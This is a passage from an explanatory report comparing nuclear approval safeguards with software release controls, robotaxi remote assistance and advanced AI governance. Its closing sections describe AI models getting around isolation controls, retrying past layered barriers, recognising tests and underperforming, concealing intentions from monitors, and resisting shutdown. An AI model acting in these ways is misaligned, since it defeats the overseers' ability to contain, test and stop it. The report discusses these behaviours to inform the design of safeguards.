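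The reporting rules also have a gap. Companies must now tell the state about each "immobilization", but the term covers only stops in a traffic lane that end when a person retrieves or drives the car. Over 96% of Waymo's long stops in the blackout would not count as immobilizations. The utilities commission collects data on all stops of two minutes or more, but Waymo claims confidentiality for its regular reports. Waymo released the blackout figures after first withholding them.

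The United States has no federal standards for remote assistance. Senator Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate and is drafting a bill, according to his office. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for licensing companies that run vehicles with nobody in charge on board, and leaves the detail to regulations. Germany's 2021 law requires a human technical supervisor who can approve a manoeuvre that the vehicle proposes, or switch the vehicle off remotely.

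In December 2023, China's transport ministry set a minimum of one remote safety officer for every three fully driverless taxis. Waymo had one agent for about 43 cars in February 2026. With China's ratio, the imaginary company above would have 333 agents, who could clear 500 requests a minute and cope easily with the blackout. It would also have to pay more than three times as many staff every day.

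### What the remedies cost

Waymo's main remedy was to reduce the number of confirmation requests. It can now mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there cross dark signals with fewer confirmations. An internal alert also goes off when requests about signals suddenly rise. As a result, people check fewer crossings. The 7,000 crossings are only modest evidence that the cars can manage without that check. By the rule of three, even if none had gone wrong, they would show only that fewer than about 1 in 2,300 crossings goes wrong, and agents had confirmed some of the 7,000. If the software misjudges a certain kind of junction, every car in the region is likely to make the same mistake.

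Employing spare staff would let people keep checking decisions when requests surge, but those staff would be idle most of the time. The imaginary company would need 167 agents to handle 250 requests a minute, and on an ordinary day about 100 of them would have nothing to do. Sharing agents between cities lowers the cost, and Waymo already does this from centres in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. Sharing works when one city has a problem, but not when a faulty update affects every city at once. At the March hearing, Waymo would not say how many staff it had added for surges.

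A company can also limit the number of cars in an area. In the example, 600 cars would send exactly as many requests as the agents can clear. The other 400 would provide no extra transport during a blackout, because the agents can release only 150 cars a minute. On every other day they would carry passengers, so a permanent limit is expensive. Zoox, Amazon's driverless taxi company, instead makes fewer cars available when its agents are overstretched.

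A temporary limit has to come early. Waymo took about 55 minutes to suspend rides after requests surged, and most of the city's reports of stuck cars came from the two hours after that. California can now restrict the size of a company's fleet when public safety requires it. Koopman and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, want to go further, with extra permit conditions for fleets above a certain size, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*.

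Cars could also pull over when no answer comes, as Aurora designs its trucks to do. That is harder in a city, where the kerb may be full or out of reach for a car stuck in traffic. Agents could at least prioritise cars that are blocking an ambulance or a line of other cars. To support this, the company's system would have to treat the cars as a group and identify which one is holding up the rest.

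San Francisco wants companies to rehearse such emergencies with city staff. On the night of the blackout, the city sent companies two messages to avoid the area around the Grant Avenue fire, but a Waymo car still blocked the street. City officials asked Waymo to feed such messages directly into its software, but its representative would not commit to that at the hearing. California's two-minute rule now requires companies to clear the area, but someone still has to come and move any car that is stuck there.

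## Should a software update need approval from more than one person?

For software on millions of machines, the closest counterpart to a launch order is a release, which sends a new version to the machines in use. A handful of people decide which software a driverless fleet runs, and each release can change the behaviour of every car at once. Remote staff cannot check every decision the cars make, but releases are rare compared with the millions of turns and stops that cars make every day. There is usually time for several people to examine a release before it goes out.

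Software updates differ from nuclear launches in ways that matter for approval. A nuclear launch would almost always be a mistake, whereas most updates are improvements and some are urgent. A company can also send an update to one machine in a thousand, wait, and withdraw it if something breaks, but a president cannot test a launch on a small scale first.

### From a programmer's change to a million machines

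Software companies differ in detail, but a careful release usually goes through six steps.

Checking an update starts with code review, the software industry's everyday two-person rule. A second person must read and accept a programmer's change before it joins the main program. Automated tests then run the changed program on prepared cases and compare the results with known right answers.

Next, a computer translates the programmers' text into the file that machines will run, and the company signs that file. Signing software computes a short fingerprint of the file and combines it with a private key, a secret number that only the company holds. Every machine carries a matching public key, which can check a signature but cannot produce one, so the machine can reject a file that an outsider wrote or altered. Like the authentication code in a launch order, the signature proves who sent the file,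 but a faulty file can still carry a valid signature.

Intruders can also alter software after it has been reviewed but before it is signed. In 2020 SolarWinds, which sells software for managing computer networks, learned that attackers had altered its product while the company's computers were building it. SolarWinds signed the altered version, and as many as 18,000 customers installed it. Anyone who approves a release therefore needs to know that the file matches the source code the reviewers read, for instance by building it on two separate computers and comparing the files' digital fingerprints.

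The last three steps are staged rollout, monitoring and rollback. In a staged rollout, the company first releases the update to a few machines, called the canary group, and widens the release only if nothing goes wrong. Engineers monitor crashes and errors in this group, and if the new version does worse than the old one, they roll back by reinstalling the old one.

A small canary group catches common faults but misses rare ones. By the rule of three, if 8,500 machines run without trouble, we can rule out only faults that would strike more than about 1 machine in 2,800 over the same period. Rare faults are even harder to catch in cars. If Waymo tried a new version on 1% of its 4,488 cars, each driving the 150 miles a day guessed earlier, a fault that causes a crash every 100,000 miles would take about 15 days on average to cause its first crash.

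- 45 cars × 150 miles = 6,750 miles a day
- chance of a crash in the test group within a day: about 6.5%
- chance within a week: about 38%
- crashes once all 4,488 cars have the update: nearly 7 a day

A staged rollout for cars therefore has to track something more common than crashes, such as hard braking, and last long enough for the test cars to encounter the situations the update affects. A few dozen cars might go days without encountering a confusingly coned-off freeway lane, the situation Waymo's update of 6 November was supposed to handle.

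### Any two of three

The internet's domain name system, which turns names into the numbers that computers use to find each other, has one of the best-known threshold authorisation schemes outside the military. To prevent forgeries, each level of the system certifies the keys of the level below, and the whole chain depends on one master key at the top, or root. ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates the system, keeps that key inside tamper-resistant devices at two guarded sites, in California and Virginia.

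Each site has seven volunteers from the internet community, known as crypto officers, and at least three officers must take part before the devices will use the master key. ICANN holds a signing ceremony about four times a year. Staff open the safes, and the officers unlock deposit boxes holding the smartcards that activate a device. The device then signs the working keys for the next three months. Everyone follows a published script, and ICANN broadcasts the event.

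If each officer independently had a 1% chance of wrongly approving, three or more of the seven would do so about once in 29,000 times. If each independently had a 1% chance of being absent, fewer than three would turn up about once in 500 million times. In the spring of 2020 the pandemic kept officers at home, so their absences shared a cause and the second figure did not apply. ICANN had officers post their box keys to its staff and follow the ceremony by video, and it signed nine months of working keys instead of three. This kept the system running, but it gave staff the keys that officers hold to prevent staff from acting alone.

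A company approving updates could use a smaller version, in which any two of three named people must sign. With each of them wrongly approving 1% of the time, the chance that a bad release gets through is:

- exactly two approve: 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 = 0.000297
- all three approve: 0.01³ = 0.000001
- total: 0.000298, or about 0.03%

The same calculation gives the chance that a good release stalls because two of the three approvers are unavailable. When both of two people must sign, a bad release has a 0.01% chance of approval and a good one has a 1.99% chance of stalling, as for two launch keys. For a company that makes 1,000 releases a year, 20 of them bad, requiring both of two holds up about 20 good releases a year and lets a bad one through once in 500 years. Requiring any two of three holds up a good release about once in three years and lets a bad one through once in 170 years. Most companies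 would gladly accept the higher risk of a bad release in exchange for far fewer delays.

But 1% is plausible only for some kinds of wrongful approval, such as those made with a stolen key or by an employee who has turned against the company. A conscientious reviewer can easily miss a subtle bug half the time, and at that rate the results are very different.

| Who must approve | Bad release passes if each person errs 1% of the time | Bad release passes if each person errs 50% of the time |
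|---|---|---|
| One person | 1% | 50% |
| Both of two | 0.01% | 25% |
| Any two of three | 0.03% | 50% |

If each approver misses a bug half the time, requiring approval from any two of three people is no better than requiring it from one, and it is worse if they miss the bug more often. Threshold authorisation, which requires a minimum number of approvals, protects a release against thieves and rogue employees. A company needs better tests and a gradual rollout to guard against honest mistakes that are hard to see.

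### The file that crashed 8.5 million computers

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows, where a fault can bring down the whole computer. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 it sent customers a small file describing new patterns of attack, and machines that loaded the file crashed. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) records that the company withdrew the file 78 minutes later. By then it had affected about 8.5 million devices, under 1% of all Windows machines, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). Many of these devices belonged to businesses that run critical services, and the crash grounded flights around the world. Withdrawing the file did not fix computers that had already crashed, and technicians had to repair many by hand. About 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows installations were back online after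 ten days.

The format for these files had 21 fields, but the program that read them supplied only 20 values. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the mismatch went unnoticed from February because the 21st field held a wildcard in the tests and in the first four files released in this format. A wildcard matches anything, so the program never looked for the missing value. The July file was the first to require a specific match in that field, so the program read past the end of its list and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's automatic checker had passed the file because it was built on the assumption that 21 values would be supplied.

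CrowdStrike had run functional tests, a stress test and an automatic check, and had made four earlier releases without problems. None of these could have revealed the fault, which made this a common-cause failure among safeguards. A second person asked to approve the July file would have seen that the tests had passed and very probably approved it.

The missing safeguard was staged rollout. CrowdStrike already released its main program in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters, and let customers stay one or two versions behind. It exempted the pattern files, which it designed for speed and classed as configuration data instead of code. The fault was easy to detect because it crashed the computers that loaded the file. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1% of those machines first and watched them for an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The company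 has since started releasing these files in stages and lets customers decide when to receive them.

### Three signatures and one screen

Requiring several approvals can fail to prevent a theft even when the rule is followed. Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, kept reserves in a digital wallet that released money only after three people had signed. On 21 February 2025 its staff signed what appeared to be a routine internal transfer, and thieves emptied the wallet. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) puts the loss at about $1.5 billion and attributes the theft to the North Korean state.

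The signers had looked at the transfer on a web page supplied by Safe, the company behind the wallet. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025) explain in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* that the attackers had broken into a Safe developer's computer and used it to alter the page. The page behaved normally for other customers. When one of Bybit's signers used it, it displayed the expected transfer but submitted a different request for signature, one that gave the thieves control of the wallet.

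The signers also had devices that could have shown them the real request. But the data was hard for a person to read, and Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* reports that they approved the request without checking its full details on the devices. Rivas and colleagues consider such blind signing highly likely and think designers should plan for it. Even a careful signer might have let the request pass, because Bybit had legitimately approved a transaction with the same unusual feature a month earlier.

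Because all three signers saw the same falsified page, their signatures gave about as much protection as one. Like officers faced with a false missile warning, they needed a source of information that bypassed the faulty display. Rivas and colleagues also suggest a separate program that compares each request with a fixed policy, such as a list of permitted kinds of transfer. The falsified page would not have affected that check.

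Approvers of a software update often all read the same dashboard of test results. If an attacker controls the dashboard, or if the tests miss the fault as CrowdStrike's did, a third or fourth approver adds very little protection. It would help more if one approver received the file's fingerprint and the test results through a separate system.

The altered page was also an unauthorised release. The attackers needed to compromise only one developer's computer to change a live page that customers relied on to move billions of dollars. If Safe's servers had required a second signature from another machine for every change, the attackers would have had to break into both machines. The theft is therefore evidence that the company that makes the display should require a second approver for its releases, and that customers should not rely on several approvers who all see the same display.

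### When everyone depends on one supplier

A release in July introduced the defect behind the Microsoft 365 outage of 12 to 14 November 2026, but no release triggered the outage itself. Many customers could not reach their email from 16:20 UTC on 12 November until 16:10 the next day, and Microsoft declared the incident resolved early on 14 November, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*.

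In its final report, Microsoft (2026) blames a dormant Windows defect in the gateway servers that connect users to its email service. The defect took effect when three ordinary conditions coincided: planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams chat service had moved onto the same servers, and North American use was at its peak. Servers froze, and automatic systems sent their traffic to healthy servers, which then froze too. At the worst point, more than 80% of the gateway servers were unresponsive. The Straits Times' *Microsoft bug undetected since July triggered worldwide outage* (2026) adds that servers returning to service failed again under the waiting traffic, a problem much like the queue of Waymo cars in the San Francisco blackout.

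The Microsoft 365 outage is not an argument for more approvals, because the July update that caused it had passed all the usual checks. Microsoft released the update in stages over several weeks without seeing a problem, according to the report quoted in Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026). Its load tests used older, weaker machines, which it reasonably expected to fail first, but the defect was worse on powerful ones. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*, quotes a Microsoft executive who said the usual rollback tools could not quickly undo a change made months before, so engineers had to write a new update.

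The outage is better evidence about dependence on one provider. Day, Anderson and Constantz (2026), in *Microsoft Says Services Fully Restored After Outage Roiled World*, report that the software bundle has more than 450 million commercial users and that complaints came from over 70 countries. Britain's National Health Service rescheduled some procedures, and several police forces could not take crime reports online, according to Claims Journal's *Microsoft Says Making Progress Fixing One of Its Longest Outages* (2026). Most of the insured loss estimates collected by Howard (2026), in *Insurance Loss Estimates for Microsoft Outage Range From $100M to $700M*, fall between $100 million and $700 million, and they exclude the larger cost of uninsured lost work.

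Each of those customers could have had excellent procedures and still lost its email. The Italian lawyer Stefano Mele told Bloomberg that the problem was a lack of backup services from other providers. A second supplier would help, as a second kind of sensor helps in missile warning, but an organisation would have to pay for it every day and practise switching over. A city whose driverless taxis all came from one company would also have to decide whether a second supplier was worth the expense and effort.

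Microsoft responded by declaring a "Code Red". Claims Journal's *Microsoft Declares 'Code Red' After Historic Outage, Internal Memos Show* (2026) describes a target of resolving future worldwide failures within an hour, and work on turning away excess traffic, confining traffic to regions and recovering faster. These measures limit the damage from faults that have already got through, which is the right priority after a fault that passed every check. The barriers will need testing, though, because Microsoft already had separations between regions, and a further fault stopped them from containing the November failure. In an earlier outage, described in TechRadar's *Here's why your Microsoft Office stopped working this week*, a fault in the system that runs Microsoft's staged rollouts sent a change meant for a test group to all the groups at once.

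### A hostile update to a fleet of cars

A car that installs software over the air can receive a harmful update the same way. *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* (2015) describes how the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek reached a Jeep Cherokee over the mobile phone network, entered through its entertainment system, and installed their own software on a chip that could send commands to the rest of the car. The chip did not check whether the software was signed. They could then interfere with the transmission and, at low speed, with the brakes and steering. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles.

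Miller and Valasek noted that an attacker could have written a program that spread from one vulnerable vehicle to the next. An attacker who controlled a carmaker's update system would not need such a program, because the company's servers would deliver the attack to every car.

In *Cyberphysical risks of hacked internet-connected vehicles* (2019), Skanda Vivek and colleagues modelled hacked cars stopping in Manhattan at rush hour. Stopping a random 20% of cars split the street network into disconnected islands, and 10% was enough to keep emergency vehicles from getting through. The model leaves out deliberate collisions, which would make matters worse, and tow trucks, which would make them better. Driverless taxis make up far less than a tenth of the traffic in any large city, but the ordinary cars that a big carmaker updates over the air could come much closer to that share. Vivek and colleagues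 recommend dividing connected cars among separate networks, so that one intrusion cannot reach enough of them to block a city.

Engineers have also built approval by more than one key into the car itself. In a design called Uptane, published in 2016, the car installs an update only if two sources agree. One is a list of approved software, signed with keys that the company keeps offline. The other is an online server that chooses which version each car should receive. An attacker who takes over the server therefore cannot make the car accept software that is not on the signed list. The design can also require signatures from several keys. Because the check happens in the car, a hurried manager or a hacker inside the company's network cannot skip it. In this respect it resembles a permissive action link, which still works if the people guarding the weapon fail.

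Two United Nations regulations govern vehicle cybersecurity and software updates in the European Union, Japan and other places that apply them. The United States does not take part. Regulation 155 requires carmakers to run a cybersecurity management system that an approval authority has assessed. Its list of threats includes employees who abuse their access, tampering with the update process and theft of a software supplier's cryptographic keys. Regulation 156 requires carmakers to protect updates from manipulation, test them, record which version each type of car should have, and work out whether an update changes anything that the authorities approved. If it does, the carmaker must go back to the authorities. The car must also be able to restore the old version, or reach a safe state, if an installation fails.

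Neither regulation sets the number of people who must approve a release. Both specify results and leave the method to the company, so a carmaker that lets one engineer send an update to every car could breach them only if an assessor judged its protection against insiders inadequate. The fallback in Regulation 156 applies only when an update fails to install, so it would not help with an update that installs correctly but makes the car drive badly.

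### What waiting costs

The best argument against requiring more approvals is that some updates repair flaws that criminals are about to exploit. *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that on 21 October 2026 the makers of PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, issued emergency repairs for two critical flaws. Word had leaked early. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their own sites, according to *PHP2Shell postmortem* (TechTarget, December 2026), which means they preferred a partial shutdown to running the flawed version. *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (SC Media UK, October 2026) reports that by 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass attacks. The episode is stronger evidence that site owners feared delay than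 that delay caused harm.

Staged rollout has a weakness when the update is a security fix, because attackers can compare the repaired version with the old one and find the flaw while machines in the later stages are still exposed. In a memo quoted by Claims Journal, Microsoft managers complained that an urgent fix had taken five to six days to reach all of the company's systems worldwide.

A hypothetical case shows which kind of delay matters. Ten million machines have a flaw, attackers break into 0.1% of the unrepaired ones each hour, and the fix has a 1% chance of crashing every machine that installs it.

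| How the company releases the fix | Expected break-ins | Expected crashes |
|---|---|---|
| To everyone at once | almost none | 100,000 |
| To 1% for an hour, then everyone | about 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Evenly over five days | nearly 600,000 | very few |

The short trial is by far the best of the three options if a crash and a break-in do equal harm and a crash shows up within the hour. Waiting fifteen minutes for a second person to sign would add about 2,500 break-ins. That harm is small compared with the others, and the company can keep it small by naming three approvers in different time zones and requiring any two to sign. Urgency is therefore mainly an argument against slow stages, and it counts against a second signature only when the second person is unavailable.

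The other objection, that routine approvals become automatic, is harder to answer. If a company ships ten releases a day and one in a thousand is bad, an approver sees a bad one about every hundred days. Approving without reading takes a second and is right 99.9% of the time. Adding a second approver gives each a reason to trust the other, as the crews at Minot trusted the crews before them.

Companies can avoid much of this by rarely requiring a second approval. Code review, tests and monitoring can be enough for an ordinary update released in stages. A second person should have to approve changes to the signing keys, updates to how a car behaves in traffic and, above all, any request to skip the stages and release to every machine at once. Had CrowdStrike worked this way, a second person would have had to decide whether the July file was urgent enough to skip the trial, which test results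 could not show.

One person should be able to stop a release. The Minuteman system lets a single crew cancel another crew's lone vote, and software companies can be even more permissive because a halted rollout usually leaves the remaining machines on a version that already worked. Stopping a release without good reason delays it by a few hours. That delay matters more for a security fix, so a second person should be able to restart one. Ordering moving cars to stop should need approval from two people, because a whole fleet halting in traffic is itself a hazard.

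## Which nuclear safeguards could be applied to advanced AI systems?

Approving a release works best when software behaves the same in use as in testing. Developers now give advanced AI systems a goal and let them work out the steps, so people can approve a system without knowing what it will do. The most direct proposal for borrowing nuclear safeguards concerns AI that commands weapons, where the danger is most like that of nuclear weapons.

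### Military AI and the person at the top

Soldiers have some room to question an order, carry it out slowly, or refuse it if it is plainly unlawful. Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, written for the research organisation Forethought, calls this room a safety valve because it keeps one corrupt order from moving the whole force. Autonomous systems that obey perfectly would remove it. The US Air Force is already developing drones that fly under the direction of a single crewed aircraft, and a lead drone could direct a swarm. If an army automated every layer this way, a hacker, a coup plotter or a misbehaving AI system could take over the entire force by controlling a single point.

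The danger grows well before that extreme. In a hypothetical example, ten commanders hold equal shares of a force, and an attacker must compromise six of them but has only a 5% chance of compromising each.

- ten independent commanders: about 1 in 360,000
- one commander with the whole force: 1 in 20
- ten AI commanders with a shared flaw that the attacker has a 0.5% chance of finding: about 1 in 200

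Torges sorts the safeguards that nuclear states have developed against concentrated control into three groups. The examples here come from American practice.

| Group | Purpose | Nuclear example |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity of command | The force acts only on genuine orders | Authentication codes in a launch message |
| Containment | One compromised point reaches only part of the force | One weapon's code does not reveal another's |
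| Soundness of command | Someone checks the order itself | Officers' duty to refuse an illegal order |

According to Torges, commanders have good reason to want integrity and containment, which protect their control. They often resist checks on the order itself because these constrain them, and such checks usually need their agreement.

In the United States, the president alone can authorise a nuclear launch. American doctrine, quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, defines nuclear command as authority exercised by the president and requires it to be assured, timely, secure, survivable and enduring. None of these requirements concerns whether the order is wise. The president can veto a bill that would give someone else a say in launches, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of both chambers of Congress. In China, launch authority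 similarly rests solely with the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*.

Self-interest is not the only reason for sole authority, which also allows a fast response to an attack and prevents an appointee from overruling an elected president. The claim also fails for commanders lower down. Officers disliked permissive action links, even though these protect the integrity of command, and the Army resisted extra safety switches. Commanders seem to welcome controls on the people below them and resist controls on themselves. If so, a general with a drone force would gladly pay for protection against hackers but might object to a lock that only the president could open.

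Torges's third group includes subordinates refusing orders on narrow grounds such as legality. Developers could try to train military AI to refuse in the same way, but ten thousand drones running one model would probably all refuse or all obey. Human refusals are useful partly because different people judge the same order differently. Anyone able to retrain the model could also remove the refusal, so changing the model should need approval from several people, including some whom the commander cannot dismiss.

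### Access to the weights

Civilian developers already use some of these safeguards. An AI model consists largely of its weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone who copies them and has enough computers can run the model without the developer's controls. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) lists approval by several people among the company's controls on access to unreleased weights, along with encryption, logging and continuous monitoring.

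The two-person rule suits access to model weights because few people should ever need the raw files, and making one of them wait an hour for a second person's approval does little harm. Weights also take much longer to copy than a launch code, which is short enough to memorise. If a model's weights fill two terabytes and the network lets out only one megabyte a second, copying them takes about 23 days. OpenAI restricts outgoing connections by default from the environments in which its models run.

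The comparison is much weaker after a theft. A stolen warhead still has its coded lock. Weights can be encrypted, but a computer has to decrypt them to run the model, so the key must be available for as long as the model is in service. A theft of weights may also go unnoticed because copying a file leaves the original in place, whereas a count would have shown that the six warheads flown out of Minot were gone.

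### Reviews between stages

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and public release. According to a Japanese news summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), both the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model enters the next stage. The safeguards change from stage to stage.

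| Stage | Where the model works | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated computers | Isolation, monitoring |
| Staff use | Real work, with access to the internet, company messages and source code | Alignment, filters, monitoring |
| Public release | Customers' own tasks | Alignment, filters, later investigation |

OpenAI relies on isolating models during research because it does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. Letting staff use a model is the step most like arming a weapon, and OpenAI calls it a large change in danger. The model then works outside isolation for as long as staff use it, whereas a warhead's barriers open only for the moments before its intended use. The review before staff use therefore deserves at least as much care as the one before public release.

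OpenAI calls its approach defence in depth, but alignment and monitoring may not fail independently. The company notes that a model is easier to monitor if it writes down an intention to cheat while reasoning. A model that had learned to conceal its intentions could defeat both layers. Suppose each layer fails once in 100 cases, and half of the alignment failures involve concealment that also defeats monitoring. Both layers then fail in about one case in 200, compared with one in 10,000 if the failures were independent.

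The final decision resembles the president's. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, top management can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Torges's claim seems to hold here too, since the group only advises. Management does sometimes accept restraint that slows the company's work. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. But this restraint is voluntary, so it offers no protection if managers decide against it.

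A rule written in advance is somewhat stronger than advice given when the decision is made. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, identifies commitments to halt development if dangerous abilities appear before the safeguards for them are ready. The company that writes such a rule can usually change it, though OpenAI promises to publish any material change to its governance framework, with reasons, within 30 days.

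Judgement also plays a much larger part in deciding whether a risk is acceptable than it did under the Walske criteria. OpenAI's governance framework covers, among other things, incidents that could kill more than 50 people or cost $1 billion, but it sets no maximum probability for them. Reviewers weigh the evidence as a whole and add a safety margin. When they cannot rule out that a model has reached a dangerous level of ability, the company has treated it as if it had. OpenAI also records why it considers a risk acceptable and which foreseeable changes would invalidate that reasoning. This is valuable because Sandia's early designers held a mistaken assumption about burning circuit boards for years before anyone tested it. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) similarly requires the company to model how each high-risk ability it tracks could lead to harm.

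OpenAI wants to go further and require something close to a safety case before it continues any advanced training run that rewards a model for success. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI acknowledges that such arguments are hard to make as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability adds its own complexity. By contrast, engineers can measure a weak link's melting point once and rely on it in the next design.

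### Stopping a running model

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can stop any model running on the company's research computers within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It acts on the computers that produce the model's output, so it works even if a researcher forgets to put a stop function in a program. If Control Room itself breaks down, the models' output stops. Like the weak link in a warhead, it is meant to fail into a safe state.

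Thirty-five seconds is short for a person, but 10,000 AI agents do about 97 hours of combined work in that time. OpenAI has run that many together on one mathematical problem. According to 日本時事新聞, the delay occurs because computers store their permission to run for a short time before checking it again, and the company is working to remove the delay.

Deciding to stop an AI system can take much longer than stopping it. In the September episode, monitoring flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but about two and a half hours passed before the work stopped. OpenAI now halts a job automatically if monitoring detects that a research model has reached the internet. For less clear-cut alarms, anyone on duty should be able to stop a research job without a second approval, because a mistaken stop wastes only some computing time. Stopping a model that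 hospitals or power companies depend on can cause harm, as stopping a moving car can, so the developer needs a fallback, such as an older model, and a second person should agree to the stop unless the danger is immediate.

Microsoft's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* would also require models to accept shutdown, and to fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026). The draft is open to public consultation and is meant to guide the development of Microsoft's models from 2027, as Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. A military system could be taught both to accept shutdown and to refuse unlawful orders, since it can refuse to attack and still always agree to stop.

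Training a model to accept shutdown does not guarantee that it will, so the training is more like a missile crew's discipline than a lock. It is mainly useful as a second layer, because an outside halt is more reliable if the model does not resist it.

### A system that can act on its own safeguards

Unlike nuclear locks, switches and fuses, an AI agent might try to get past the other safeguards in its system. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that the company's models got around controls meant to isolate them.

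Layered safeguards can protect less well against an agent that keeps trying than against accidents. An accident tests each barrier only once, so two independent barriers that each fail once in 1,000 times both fail in one accident in a million. An agent that can retry and keep its progress needs on average about 1,000 attempts to pass the first barrier and another 1,000 to pass the second, or about 2,000 in total rather than a million.

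Safeguards designed against people are therefore a better model than those designed against accidents. A permissive action link allows only a few wrong codes before it locks. If each barrier allowed only ten attempts, the agent's chance of passing both would be about 1 in 10,000. The equivalent for an AI system is to halt it as soon as monitoring detects an attempt to pass a barrier. This works only if monitoring detects the attempt, and at the highest of OpenAI's three tiers for loss of control, monitoring could not reliably detect a model's evasion.

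Testing is also harder for AI, because a model may recognise a test and behave differently, whereas a capacitor melts in a furnace just as it would in a burning bomber. Even OpenAI's lowest tier includes models that can tell they are under evaluation when prompted and may subtly underperform when instructed. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the isolation it uses to confine models, much as Sandia's engineers burned and crushed their own parts to test them. This should reveal weaknesses that human testers miss, although the next model to be confined may be more capable than those that tested the barrier.

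OpenAI uses both AI agents and human reviewers to investigate misuse after release. Using AI to monitor AI raises Sagan's worry that a new guard may turn out to be the thief. A monitor that comes from the same training as the system it watches may share the flaw it is meant to catch. Using a monitor that has a different design and no power to change the safeguards reduces that risk.

### Copies, chips and companies

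Other differences matter more for keeping AI out of the wrong hands than for controlling it inside a company. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make and give off radiation that inspectors can detect. AI has no such ingredient, though advanced chips come closest because they are physical objects from a few suppliers. Chips are harder to detect than nuclear material, and controlling them becomes much less effective once someone publishes a model's weights, because running a model takes far less computing than training it.

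Private companies lead the development of AI, whereas governments controlled the bomb from the start. One company's approval rule does not bind its competitors, and a company that requires a second person's approval may lose customers to one that does not. Nuclear-armed states also differ in how strictly they guard their weapons, but there are only nine of them, and none sells access to its arsenal.

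### What researchers draw from nuclear history

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to make recommendations about AI. The works fall into four areas: the early years of a new technology, international security, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. Most of their lessons concern diplomacy and regulation, and few concern the devices and procedures that prevent an accidental or unauthorised launch.

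One exception is the idea of "Permissive Action Links for AI". Jeffrey Ding studied when the United States shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. He found that complex technologies were hard to share without close cooperation and trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. A company or country that invented a good lock for AI models might face the same problem in sharing it with a rival.

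The researchers disagree about secrecy. Katja Grace found that the physicist Leó Szilárd had at best limited success in persuading colleagues to keep their fission work secret before the atomic bomb existed. Toby Ord concludes from Soviet spying on the American bomb project that developers should not put off safety work until just before they build a powerful AI, because close rivals would leave little time for it. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe argue that secrecy can do harm by damaging deliberation and the trust needed for cooperation. This complicates the case for guarding model weights. A company can keep the weights secret and still publish how it guards them, but some details would help a thief.

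Analysts also disagree about inspection. Many propose an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, but most stress that software is much harder to monitor than uranium and that the agency has had trouble enforcing its own rules. Mauricio Baker is more hopeful. He thinks verification could become about as manageable as it was for nuclear arms if inspectors concentrate on chips and governments prepare the methods early.

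Stafford and colleagues modelled a race to develop AI and found that investing in safety can increase the danger if it leads developers to deploy less mature systems sooner. This resembles the overcompensation that Sagan described in nuclear security. A company that adds a 35-second halt and then runs riskier experiments may be no safer than before.

Hatz argues that comparing AI with nuclear weapons can be useful even if the match is not close, in reply to critics who object that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, is a general-purpose technology. The comparison can supply concepts, show what will not work, and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. A nuclear policy that would fail for AI is still informative if it is clear why it would fail.

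Applying an individual nuclear safeguard to AI requires little similarity between the two technologies. Ee and colleagues use the Goldsboro accident to argue for layered protection of advanced AI, and their argument doesn't require AI to resemble a hydrogen bomb in any other way. Approval by several people works only if the act is rare enough to review, there is time to review it, and the approvers don't all rely on the same information. Requests for access to a model's weights can meet those conditions, but an agent that takes thousands of actions an hour acts too often for people to approve each step.

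## Who approves the safeguards, and who inspects them?

In the United States, officials must approve written safety rules for a nuclear weapon before it enters service, and inspectors then repeatedly check the units that handle it. No outside body has to approve an advanced AI model before its release. The rules for driverless cars fall between the two and differ from country to country.

### The weapon safety programme

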